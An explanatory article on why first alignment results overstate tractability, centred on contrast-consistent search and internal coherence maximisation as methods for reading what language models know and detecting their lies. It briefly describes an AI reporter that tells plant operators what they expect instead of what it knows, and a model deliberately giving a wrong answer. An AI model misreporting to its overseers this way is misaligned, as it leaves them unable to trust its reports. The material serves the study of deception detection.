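# Why early positive alignment results often overstate a problem's tractability

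## What a first result can show about how hard a problem is

Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and to give people ways to check whether they do. Open problems include detecting lies by language models, working out what a neural network computes internally, and supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Most of these problems have had a first result, meaning the earliest published positive finding for a method on the problem, before independent tests. Readers tend to take a first result as evidence about the problem as well as the method, and expect that a few more papers should solve it. Later tests have often shown that the result was smaller than it looked, or that it had little to do with the hard part of the problem.

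### Tractability

"How hard is this problem?" has a fairly exact meaning in the literature on choosing causes, whose authors try to decide which of the world's problems deserve the next donation or the next career. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed their method around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a grant-making project, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. The initials stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness. Tractability is how much of a problem a given amount of additional work solves. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from an organisation that advises people on careers, uses the name "solvability" and puts it as a question: if direct effort on the problem doubled, what fraction of the remaining problem would one expect to solve? The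 guide's scale runs from 0.01 per cent to 100 per cent. The three factors multiply:

good done per extra researcher = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra researcher)

Suppose 50 people work on a problem, and solving all of it would do 1,000 units of good, or 10 units for each per cent solved. Suppose also that doubling the workforce would solve 10 per cent of the problem, the baseline Thomas Kwa (2022) uses in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*. That averages 0.1 per cent solved for each 1 per cent increase in the workforce. One more researcher is a 2 per cent increase, and so does 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 2 units of good. If the doubling would actually solve only 1 per cent, the same researcher does 0.2 units. And if every doubling solves a similar share, as Kwa assumes,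 solving 10 per cent would take ten doublings instead of one, or roughly a thousand times the original workforce.

The formula cannot be wrong, because the middle quantities cancel, so it contains no information about the prospects of any particular problem, as the forum author finm points out in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024). Someone has to supply the figure for tractability. 80,000 Hours describes it as typically the hardest of the three factors to score, because it requires a forecast, and suggests asking whether there are promising but unproven approaches that people could test with few resources, and whether a related area has a good track record. A first result is evidence of this kind. It also seems to show that a plan of attack exists, and Kwa treats the lack of one as one of the few reasons to place a problem far below the baseline.

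How far can one paper move the estimate? Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) models a problem as having a threshold, an amount of work that solves it completely, whose position nobody knows. The 2024 post adds a simplifying assumption, which finm admits is almost certainly false in detail: the threshold is equally likely to fall within any doubling of effort between a low estimate x and a high estimate y. Raising total effort from z₀ to z₁ then raises the chance of a solution by

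log(z₁/z₀) ÷ log(y/x)

Suppose a problem will take between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years to solve, with the probability spread evenly on a log scale, and the world will put in 200 anyway. Doubling that to 400 raises the chance of solving it by log 2 ÷ log 1,000, or about 10 percentage points. If readers then conclude from a promising paper that the problem cannot need more than 1,000 researcher-years, the same doubling adds log 2 ÷ log 10, or about 30 points. The estimated return has tripled, but the increase is justified only if the paper gave good grounds for ruling out the upper part of the range.

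### Three claims and two gaps

Take an invented case. A team has a language model answer 1,000 trivia questions, half of them honestly and half with a lie, and builds a detector that tells the lies from the honest answers 95 per cent of the time. Readers of the paper easily run three claims together:

- The detector scored 95 per cent on these questions, with this model.
- The detector works: it picks out lies.
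- Detecting deception in AI systems will yield to more work of this kind.

The experiment supports the reported score, but better tests could still undermine the conclusion that the detector works. Another team might reword the instruction to lie and find that accuracy drops to 70 per cent. Or somebody might notice that the model's lies are shorter than its honest answers, and that counting words alone gives 93 per cent accuracy.

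Some of the clearest counts of how often positive results rest on weak comparisons come from outside alignment. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed attempts to solve the equations of fluid flow faster with machine learning than with standard numerical methods. Of the 76 articles that claimed to do so, 60 (79 per cent) used a weak baseline. Some compared a rough machine-learning solution with a far more accurate, and therefore slower, conventional one. Others chose a slow conventional algorithm where a much faster one existed. McGreivy and Hakim re-ran ten of the comparisons with a stronger conventional method, which beat the machine-learning solver in seven. They had picked mainly highly cited articles on fairly simple versions of the equations, so seven in ten is not a rate for the whole field. They also found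 that articles with a fair comparison tended to report smaller gains.

Noise and selection can produce the same shrinkage even without a weak opponent. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) points to two causes. Researchers who use the same test data repeatedly end up fitting its quirks. Estimates of accuracy also scatter on both sides of the true value, and because high accuracy is favored for publication, the published estimates tend to be too high.

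Even if a detector caught instructed lies about trivia in every model and every wording, the problem it was built for might remain hard. Developers want a detector because a system might deceive them in pursuit of a goal they did not intend, and lies told on request may have little in common with that. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind borrow a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will then believe. A safety detector is meant to catch the poker player's kind of deception, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks examples it can confidently label as that kind.

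An answer that looks like a lie may turn out not to be one. Smith and colleagues looked at a question from an early version of one test set, in which the user says that a correct answer will help to build a bioweapon and asks for a single letter in reply. The model Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong letter, which looks like a lie, but then frequently told the user that it had done so on purpose. The makers of the test set have since made it less heavy-handed. Smith and colleagues argue that without labelled hard cases, nobody can find out whether detectors built on easy cases will work on hard ones. They do not claim that the detectors will fail, and they note that this kind of transfer has worked in many areas of machine learning. A sound result on the wrong part of the problem is harder to catch than an inflated score. It can pass every available test, whereas a better baseline or a fresh set of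 questions exposes an inflated score, often with little effort.

People criticized this inference long before alignment was a field. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Melanie Mitchell, 2021) recounts that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called it the first-step fallacy, and that his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Stuart Shieber's *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) imagines a prize for human-powered flight in the age of Leonardo. A man with big springs on his shoes wins the first round, and twenty-five years later the contestants are still making springs. Jumping higher is tractable by the definition above, as each year's springs confirm, but its tractability figure does not apply to flight. 80,000 Hours similarly warns that comparing its scores for narrow and broad problems is misleading,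 because a carefully chosen narrow problem, such as malaria, tends to score higher than a broad one, such as global health.

These analogies don't help identify which first steps lead nowhere. Mitchell's examples of over-praised first steps include GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but the same line of work produced far more capable models in the following years.

### Terms from machine learning

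A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. In a large language model, one list may hold several thousand numbers, and every layer computes a list for each word or word fragment the model reads. A list can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one direction in that space. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products, and gives one answer if the total exceeds a threshold and the other if it doesn't. Researchers find the weights by fitting them to examples with known labels, say 500 true sentences and 500 false ones. The lie detector in the invented case could be such a probe. A successful probe is evidence that the information can be read from the activations, but it does not show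 whether the network uses that information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists confusing the two as one of the field's standard errors, a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made.

A baseline is a simpler or untrained method run on the same task, and it shows how much of a score is due to the new method. The lowest baseline is guessing, which gets 50 per cent on a yes-or-no task with equal numbers of each answer. An untrained network is often more informative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "significant" brain activity, because the analysis didn't correct for the large number of statistical tests it ran. The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, replacing everything it had learned with random numbers. A probe trained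 on this randomised network's output for 300 sentences from film reviews still beat guessing at telling favourable from unfavourable, because the network's output retains some information about the input words. So if a probe scores 85 per cent on a trained network and 75 on a randomised copy, the network's training accounts for ten points of the score, not the thirty-five that a comparison with guessing would suggest.

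Researchers normally hold back some examples during fitting and test the method on those, but these examples usually come from the same dataset as the rest. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ in kind from the fitting data. For example, a probe fitted on sentences about capital cities might be tested on sentences about medicine, negated sentences, or sentences in another language. A probe that relies on an incidental feature of the original dataset can pass the ordinary test and still fail the out-of-distribution test.

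The last term is "proxy measure", a quantity that researchers measure because they cannot measure the property they care about. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for understanding. Consistency is different from honesty but easier to measure, so someone who wants to know whether a language model is honest might count how often it contradicts itself.

### Four recurring reasons

Selected demonstrations and missing baselines mostly inflate the score. With toy settings and favourable measures, the score is more often accurate, but the hard part of the problem has not been addressed. The two groups overlap somewhat.

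Research has to start with something manageable, often a toy setting, which is a simplified task or small model that stands in for the hard case. For example, a team that wants to rid AI assistants of hidden bad habits might train a small model to end every reply with a rhyme, then remove the rhyme with a hundred corrective examples. The fix works, but the team created the habit itself in an afternoon and knew what to look for. The same fix may not remove a habit that developed over months of training and that nobody has noticed.

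Researchers also choose which examples to print in a paper. Suppose a method is meant to make a rude chatbot polite. The paper could show six genuine conversations in which it does, even if the method improves 270 of 500 randomly chosen conversations and makes the other 230 worse.

A measure can favour a method even if nobody rigged it. Suppose researchers design a new tool to write short, clear explanations of what each part of a network does, and readers give the explanations nine out of ten for clarity. If asked to predict the network's next output, the same readers might do no better with the explanations than without them.

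A missing baseline is usually the easiest of these faults to fix. Suppose a paper reports that a filter reading a model's activations catches 92 per cent of dangerous requests. If a list of 200 suspicious words, which takes a morning to write, catches 91 per cent, the filter catches only one percentage point more.

These problems also occur elsewhere in machine learning, and *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (2019) lists factors that make a model look more promising than it is. Alignment is especially prone to them because researchers can rarely measure the property of interest directly. As Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, nobody can safely place an advanced system where it could do serious harm to see whether it does. Capabilities researchers can generally measure the ability they are after, so a flattering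 first score is soon followed by a direct test of that ability.

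## Contrast-consistent search: finding what a model knows without labels

In December 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues at Berkeley and Peking University proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to read the answers to yes-no questions from a language model's activations without using any correct answers (*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, 2022). A year later, a group at Google that had tried to build a deception detector with CCS concluded that it finds whatever stands out most in the activations, which is sometimes the truth.

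### What a model knows and what it reports

Developers train language models to imitate human writing, which contains mistakes, or to produce answers that raters like, and raters miss some mistakes. A model's activations may therefore carry information that contradicts the text it writes. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the problem of extracting that information "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). The hard version of the problem requires a method that works even when no human can check the answer.

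Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant. Its activations contain the information that a valve has cracked, but every gauge in the control room looks normal. The operators have added a reporter that reads the activations and answers questions. They trained it on 5,000 past incidents, using their own judgements of what had happened as the labels. Training could have produced a direct reporter, which reports the information about the valve in the activations, or a human simulator, which predicts what an operator watching the gauges would believe and gives that as its answer. The two agree on incidents the operators judged correctly, but the human simulator scores better on those they misjudged. More labels from the same operators will not help, and the operators may not find out which reporter they have until the valve bursts.

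This made an unsupervised method, one that learns from examples without labels, appealing. When Burns explained the work to alignment researchers that December, he attributed their earlier neglect of such methods mainly to "tractability concerns", because making a model honest without human supervision had seemed more or less impossible. He also had a reason to expect that success would carry over to harder cases. For a method that uses no human labels, there is little difference between questions that people can answer and questions that they cannot, so success on the first kind is some evidence that it will work on the second.

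### The method

CCS turns each yes-no question in a list into a contrast pair, the same question answered both ways, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text in each pair is true and the other false, but nobody has to label which. The researcher runs the model on both texts and records its activations at the end of each.

The two lists of activations also differ simply because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". Normalisation removes most of that difference. The researcher averages the activations over all the "Yes" texts, subtracts that average from each text's activations, and does the same for the "No" texts. If an activation averages 5 across the "Yes" texts and 1 across the "No" texts, it then averages 0 in both groups and no longer indicates which word the text ends in.

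A linear probe then turns each normalised list into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the text is true. Call it p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. CCS has no labelled examples from which to fit the weights, so it relies on two properties that such probabilities ought to have. Those of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, and a clear-cut question should get a clear answer. Each property becomes a penalty, and training adjusts the weights to make the total, averaged over all pairs, as small as possible:

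loss for one pair = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss. The second, the confidence loss, is the square of the smaller probability. For a single pair the sums come out like this:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
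| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The loss needs both terms because a probe could get zero consistency loss by answering 0.5 to everything, or zero confidence loss by answering 0 to everything. If a probe gives the same answer p to every text, its total loss is (2p − 1)² + p², or 5p² − 4p + 1, which is lowest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.20. A trained probe whose loss on new questions exceeds 0.20 therefore does worse on the method's own loss than a probe that ignores the questions.

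To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and predicts "yes" if the result is above 0.5. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the average is 0.85. But swapping p⁺ and p⁻ doesn't change the loss, as the second and third rows show, so a probe that gets every answer wrong scores as well as a perfect one. Burns and colleagues used the test labels to compute the accuracy both ways round and kept the higher figure. They also described a way to choose without labels, using compound statements, but left it out of the evaluation for simplicity.

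### The result of December 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, with tasks that included classifying film reviews as positive or negative, sorting articles by topic, and answering common-sense questions. Their baseline, "calibrated zero-shot", took the answer to which each model assigned the higher probability, after shifting the threshold so that each of the two answers was chosen half the time. Their ceiling was a supervised probe, trained with labels. Their averages exclude one of the six models, T0, because its developers had already trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

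| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. Most of the average gain came from T5, and the mean gain across the other four models was just under 2 points. Accuracy also varied about half as much between prompt wordings with CCS. Beating the models' own answers was not the main aim, and Burns found it surprising that a method using neither labels nor those answers could compete with them.

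A lie detector has to work when the model's output is wrong, so Burns and colleagues tried to induce wrong outputs. They put a series of absurd answers before each question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon, hoping the models would also answer wrongly. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8. This is the desired result, but only UnifiedQA's baseline dropped sharply. In the other five models the baseline moved by about 3 points at most, and in two of them it rose, so the prompts barely tested CCS on those models.

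Even for UnifiedQA, the result is hard to interpret. A prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have lowered accuracy simply because it was strange. The stable score also came from the model's encoder, the half that reads the input. In the decoder, the half that produces the answer, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent, about as much as zero-shot accuracy did.

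Better evidence that CCS does more than repeat a model's output came from DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanks. The team gave it Amazon reviews with no blanks and put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the text, so the output at the last word had little to do with the question. CCS got 93.7 per cent right, against 71.6 per cent for a classifier built on that output. Probes also worked on datasets they weren't fitted to. Probes fitted only to Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 per cent across the collection, slightly more than probes fitted and tested on the same dataset.

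Burns and colleagues define their task as answering yes-no questions from activations alone, and they describe the accuracy of CCS as "demonstrating that this task is tractable". That is a reasonable reading of the results for the task as they define it. Their conclusion makes the broader claim that unsupervised methods are "both a tractable and underexplored research direction". They also acknowledge that they had not tested the method on models that lie, because they had no good way to do so, and that it requires a model that evaluates whether its input is true.

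In December, Burns himself wrote even more plainly that the results did not show that anyone could distinguish a model's beliefs from what a human would say, or recover knowledge that humans lack. He was optimistic because he expected a model to contain only a few features that behave like truth, so a researcher could list them all and pick out the right one. For example, on questions no human can answer, a feature that tracks human opinion should give a probability near 50 per cent, while the feature that tracks the model's own beliefs should give a confident answer.

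### Untrained probes, twenty directions and an older technique

The paper compared CCS with the models' answers but had no baseline for the probe itself. Fabien Roger supplied one in March 2023 by testing probes with random, untrained weights. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) later used this baseline as the floor for its own experiments. On some easy datasets, the untrained probes averaged about 75 per cent accuracy. This is partly because the evaluation keeps the better of a probe's two directions, so a probe that gets 25 per cent right is scored as 75 per cent, and no probe can score below 50.

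On a dataset where a random probe reaches 75 per cent accuracy, training that takes a probe to 95 per cent adds only 20 points. Burns agreed that the random probe was the better comparison, but pointed out that the improvement still cuts the error rate from 25 to 5 per cent. He also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Roger had tested only two models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90 per cent.

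Roger also tested whether CCS had found *the* direction that represents truth. He trained one probe, then a second whose direction had to be at right angles to the first, so that it could not reuse the same information, and continued until he had twenty. Accuracy declined only slightly. With UnifiedQA, the first probe got 92 per cent and the second 91. Roger took this to mean that identifying the model's beliefs would need much more information than Burns had supposed.

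Burns disagreed about what the twenty probes had in common. In a space with a thousand dimensions, many different planes can separate the same two clusters of points, so twenty probes with different directions may still sort the points in the same way. His reading fits the data as well as Roger's does, because probes that are all about 90 per cent accurate must agree on most questions. Deciding between the two readings would require questions whose true answers differ from those predicted by some other feature the probes might be tracking.

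Roger's third finding was that the loss on questions outside the training set was sometimes above 0.20, which is worse than the constant answer. A probe can be very inconsistent and still get the question right. If the correct answer is yes and the probe gives p⁺ = 0.99 and p⁻ = 0.95, the loss is about 1.79, but the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is 0.52, so the prediction is "yes". Some of the accuracy therefore came from probes that lacked the properties that had motivated the method. Burns replied that he cared mostly about accuracy. He saw CCS as a way of sorting examples into two clusters, and since it needs no labels, one can always add the new questions to the training set.

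Scott Emmons made a different criticism in May 2023, using results already in the original paper. Burns and colleagues had also tried principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. They applied it to the differences between the two normalised lists in each pair and used the top direction as a classifier, without the consistency and confidence losses. By Emmons's calculation, PCA kept 97 per cent of the accuracy of CCS, and a second simple method kept 98 per cent. The gap is smaller in a later version of the paper, where PCA scores 70.1 per cent and CCS 71.2. Emmons concluded that nearly all of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs. If the texts in each pair differ in truth and in little else, truth is likely to be the largest difference left to find.

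PCA does reward something like consistency, however. Let a and b be the scores that a direction gives to the two texts in a pair. After normalisation each has an average of zero, and PCA looks for the direction that maximises

variance of (a − b) = average of a² + average of b² − 2 × average of ab

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when a and b have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. These similarities help explain why the two methods produce similar results, and they leave less for a purpose-built loss to contribute.

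In *Still no lie detector for language models*, first circulated in 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann (2025) tested CCS alongside a probe trained with labels and found that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". Farquhar and colleagues report their finding that CCS sometimes learns features with no correlation to truth. The labelled probe's failure suggests that a lack of labels is not the only problem. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that, for conceptual reasons, methods like these are unlikely to measure language models' beliefs even if the models have them.

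### Why any yes-no feature can reach the best loss

The argument for CCS was that truth is consistent under negation and few other features are. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss does not favour truth. Their proof works with any rule h that assigns a 1 or a 0 to each question. For example, h could be 1 if the question contains an even number of letters and 0 if the number is odd. The corresponding probe is p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.

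- The consistency loss is (h + (1 − h) − 1)², which is 0.
- One of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the smaller of the two is 0, and the confidence loss is 0.
- Both terms are squares and can't be negative, so no probe can have a lower loss than this one.
- The prediction is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, both of which equal h. The probe therefore answers "yes" exactly when the number of letters is even.

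The same four steps work for a rule that tracks the truth and for one that tracks what the Flat Earth Society believes, and both rules reach a loss of zero.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers probes with nonzero loss. It shows that any probe can be altered to follow any other rule, g, without changing its loss. Wherever the probe's prediction differs from g, the alteration replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. This reverses the prediction but keeps the consistency loss the same. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 miss a sum of 1 by 0.1, and so do 0.1 and 0.8. The confidence loss doesn't change either, because Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected version that treats probabilities near 1 the same way as probabilities near 0.

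The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a *linear* probe can express the even-letters rule or that training would find it. The number of letters in a question is of little use to a language model, whereas the model may well represent whether a statement is true. Still, the proof undercuts the argument that CCS should find truth because few other features would pass its test. If CCS finds truth, it must be because truth is prominent in the activations for those questions and that prompt, and only experiments can establish whether it is.

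### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran their main experiments on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and repeated several on two smaller models. They compared CCS with PCA and k-means, a standard way of dividing points into two clusters. They ran each method from 50 different random starts.

In the first experiment, the model read each film review twice, once followed by the claim that it was positive and once by the claim that it was negative. With ordinary prompts, the unsupervised methods were good at telling which claim was true. The team then added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent. PCA and k-means now sorted the reviews by the added word, as did a substantial number of the CCS probes, some of them with 100 per cent accuracy. The CCS probes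 differed only in their random starting weights, so the feature each one found depended on chance. A plot of the activations showed that the information about the reviews was still there, but less prominent than the added words.

The second experiment used a more natural distraction, a person's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and after each review it gave her verdict, positive or negative, chosen at random. CCS, PCA and k-means all predicted Alice's verdict instead of the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her view several times. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may simply have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her verdict matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than what Alice believed.

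A third experiment removed that cue. The task was to name the topic of a short text. The prompt included worked examples in which Alice answers correctly unless the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism, but it didn't include her view on the text in question. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer here, so the effect is weaker than in the first two experiments.

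The last variation had no planted feature. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions, accuracy with Chinchilla was poor under a standard prompt. It improved when the prompt told the model to take each question literally and beware of common myths. The model's knowledge was the same in both cases, and a researcher without labels could not have known which prompt to trust.

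When Farquhar, Varma and colleagues presented the work on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, one reader could not see how the banana result was possible, since both texts in a pair end in the same word. A probe that detected "Banana" would give p⁺ = p⁻ = 1 on half the pairs, at a loss of 2 each, so training should avoid it. An author answered that the probe instead learns to give a high probability to texts with "positive" and "Banana" or with "negative" and "Shed", and a low probability to the other two kinds. A banana pair then gets p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0, a shed pair gets the reverse, and the loss is zero, as in the theorem.

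The reader then raised a harder objection, that a linear probe only adds up contributions. If the activations have one direction for positive or negative and another for banana or shed, the probe's scores for positive-banana and negative-shed will have the same sum as its scores for positive-shed and negative-banana, whatever weights it uses. So the first two scores can't both be above a threshold while the other two are both below it. The author replied that the model itself computes the combination of the two features and represents it along a third direction, where a linear probe can read it. Normalisation doesn't remove this direction, because the combination varies just as much within the "positive" texts as within the "negative" ones.

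The author had seen this pattern in the team's unpublished plots, but described the idea that it occurs in models generally as speculation. CCS also depends on a combination of this sort when it works as intended, because a claim about a review is true when a good review is paired with the word "positive" or a bad one with "negative". Any further normalisation that removed the banana combination might therefore remove this one too. The explanation remains open to doubt, but the probes did sort the reviews by the planted words, whether or not it is correct.

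### How the estimate of difficulty changed

Farquhar and colleagues were initially enthusiastic about CCS and spent a lot of time trying to turn it into a deception detector, which would compare what a model knows with what it claims. Five of the six authors later polled themselves. They put the probability that CCS is unlikely to directly help carry out an alignment strategy at over 95 per cent. They put it at 70 per cent for all unsupervised methods based on consistency, a family that later included internal coherence maximisation, a 2025 method.

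They wrote that they had "basically returned to our priors" on ELK, which lay between "very very difficult" and "approximately impossible" for a full solution. They mostly considered partial solutions hard but possible. They argued that CCS had given no good reason to think the problem easier than people had thought before 2022, but they did not claim to have shown that it was harder. Other people had evidently become more optimistic in the meantime. The person who curated the post for the forum commented that others had often named CCS as one of the biggest recent advances in alignment, and that dozens of people had wanted to start research on it within the last year or two.

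The 70 per cent figure rests more on argument than on experiment. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from tracking what many kinds of people believe, including political factions, the superstitious and individual celebrities. These sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge, so they would all pass stricter tests of consistency. Farquhar and colleagues expect many more truth-like features than the handful Burns had expected, and they doubt that anyone could identify the right one even from a short list.

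They tried to demonstrate this and failed. They built a dataset of statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, hoping CCS would find those beliefs, but got only inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They list several possible reasons, including a bug in their code and a model too weak to detect the pattern. Most of them still gave their original hypothesis a 90 to 95 per cent probability, though one gave it 75 per cent.

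The two teams disagree most directly about whether CCS has ever found a model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues see no evidence that it has, because the views of a well-informed simulated person would match the labels on these datasets nearly as often as the model's own knowledge would. They say they would change their minds if someone showed that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of people it simulates, or found an objective way to tell which one a probe has recovered. Another reader of the post argued that a model like Chinchilla, trained only to predict human text, contains only simulated people. If that is right, experiments on such models could not have tested the hard part of ELK.

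### What survived

Schouten and Bloem re-examined when and why CCS works in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (November 2025). They ran it on Meta's Llama-2-7b with nine datasets and 30 random starts for each. It did extremely well on simple statements, with an accuracy of 99 or 100 per cent on comparisons, on translations from Spanish and on which country a city is in. It reached 93 per cent on Amazon reviews and 87 per cent on film reviews. On two other datasets, accuracy depended heavily on the random start. It averaged 59 per cent on COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and 54 per cent, barely better than guessing, on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

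Schouten and Bloem then removed one term of the loss at a time, using the five datasets on which CCS had done well. With the confidence loss alone, probes still averaged between 81 and 100 per cent accuracy. With only the consistency loss, which had been the central idea of CCS, they averaged between 60 and 70 per cent. The confidence loss pulled the probe towards the directions in which the activations vary most. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' conclusion that CCS finds prominent features.

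One comparison favoured CCS. At the answer word, PCA did about as well as CCS on the easy datasets, as Emmons would have predicted. At the full stop after the answer, PCA fell to between 51 and 56 per cent on three datasets where a typical CCS probe got 92 per cent or more. The special loss therefore helps when truth is not the largest difference between the two texts, which the averages in the original paper barely showed.

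The failure on COPA came from a difference in mood between the paired texts. Schouten and Bloem replaced probe training with a direct calculation that has no random start and ranks every direction by how strongly the two texts in a pair differ along it. The top direction for COPA separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones. For example, the dataset offers "His guests were gracious" and "His guests went hungry" as possible effects of a host serving dinner, and these differ in mood as well as plausibility. Nobody added this distraction on purpose, which answers the objection that only artificial prompts mislead such methods.

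Unlike CCS, the ranking also lets a researcher see that something is wrong before trusting the probe. If one direction scores far above the rest, the pairs probably differ in a single respect, but on the datasets where CCS was unreliable, several directions had similar scores. On COPA, the second direction predicted the right answer with 70 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS probes. But Schouten and Bloem could identify it as the one that tracked truth only by checking it against the labels.

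## Unsupervised elicitation in 2025 and 2026: a second attempt at the same problem

In June 2025 a team based mostly at Anthropic, including Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, returned to the problem that CCS had left open. Their paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025), proposed internal coherence maximisation (ICM), in which a language model labels a set of examples itself and the researchers then train it on those labels. ICM did as well as training on the correct labels on two of three standard tests, and beat training on labels from human raters on the third. Two follow-up studies in early 2026 found that much simpler methods come close to the same scores, and that methods of this kind do badly on less convenient data.

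### How internal coherence maximisation works

CCS reads a model's activations, whereas ICM uses only the words a model predicts. Each example ends with "I think this claim is", and the model's probabilities for "True" and "False" as the next word give a label. If the prompt first shows other examples with labels attached, a technique called few-shot prompting, those probabilities change, because the model tends to continue the pattern. ICM searches for a set of labels in which every label is easy to predict from the rest. The score for a set is

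α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

Wen and colleagues call the sum mutual predictability, and they start with the weight α at 50. What counts as a contradiction depends on the task. Two different answers to one maths question cannot both be true, and response A cannot be better than response B while B is better than A. Take the four claims 2 + 2 = 4, 2 + 2 = 5, 3 + 4 = 7 and 3 + 4 = 8, with invented probabilities:

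| Labels for the four claims | Probability of each label, given the other three | Mutual predictability | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False | 0.9 | −0.42 | No |
| True, False, False, True | 0.5 | −2.77 | No |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | Yes |

The first set follows a single concept, correctness, so the model can infer each label from the others. The second follows no pattern. The third is the most predictable of the three, and its contradictions are the only reason to reject it.

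Two thousand examples have far too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM builds up a good one step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, favouring those that share a question with one already labelled. The search can also return to an old example and relabel it.
3. Show the model all the other labelled examples and take whichever label it finds more probable.
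4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination for the two and keep the one with the best score.
5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, keep the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

The method includes step 4 because the penalty alone left many contradictions. Step 5 accepts some changes that lower the score early on, so that the search can escape a poor start. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61 per cent chance of being accepted at the first iteration and about 2 per cent at the thousandth. When the search ends, the researchers fine-tune the original model (train it further) on the labels and test it on new examples.

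### The results, and how much they shrank

The main tests used Meta's Llama 3 models before they were trained as chat assistants. In GSM8K the model judges solutions to school maths problems, in TruthfulQA it judges answers to the misconception questions, and in Alpaca it picks the more helpful and harmless of two replies. Asked directly, the models scored about 48 per cent on GSM8K, 60 per cent on TruthfulQA and 50 per cent on Alpaca. They were then fine-tuned on 2,048 to 2,560 examples labelled by ICM. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the fine-tuned models matched models trained on the correct labels, and on Alpaca they beat models trained on crowdsourced human labels.

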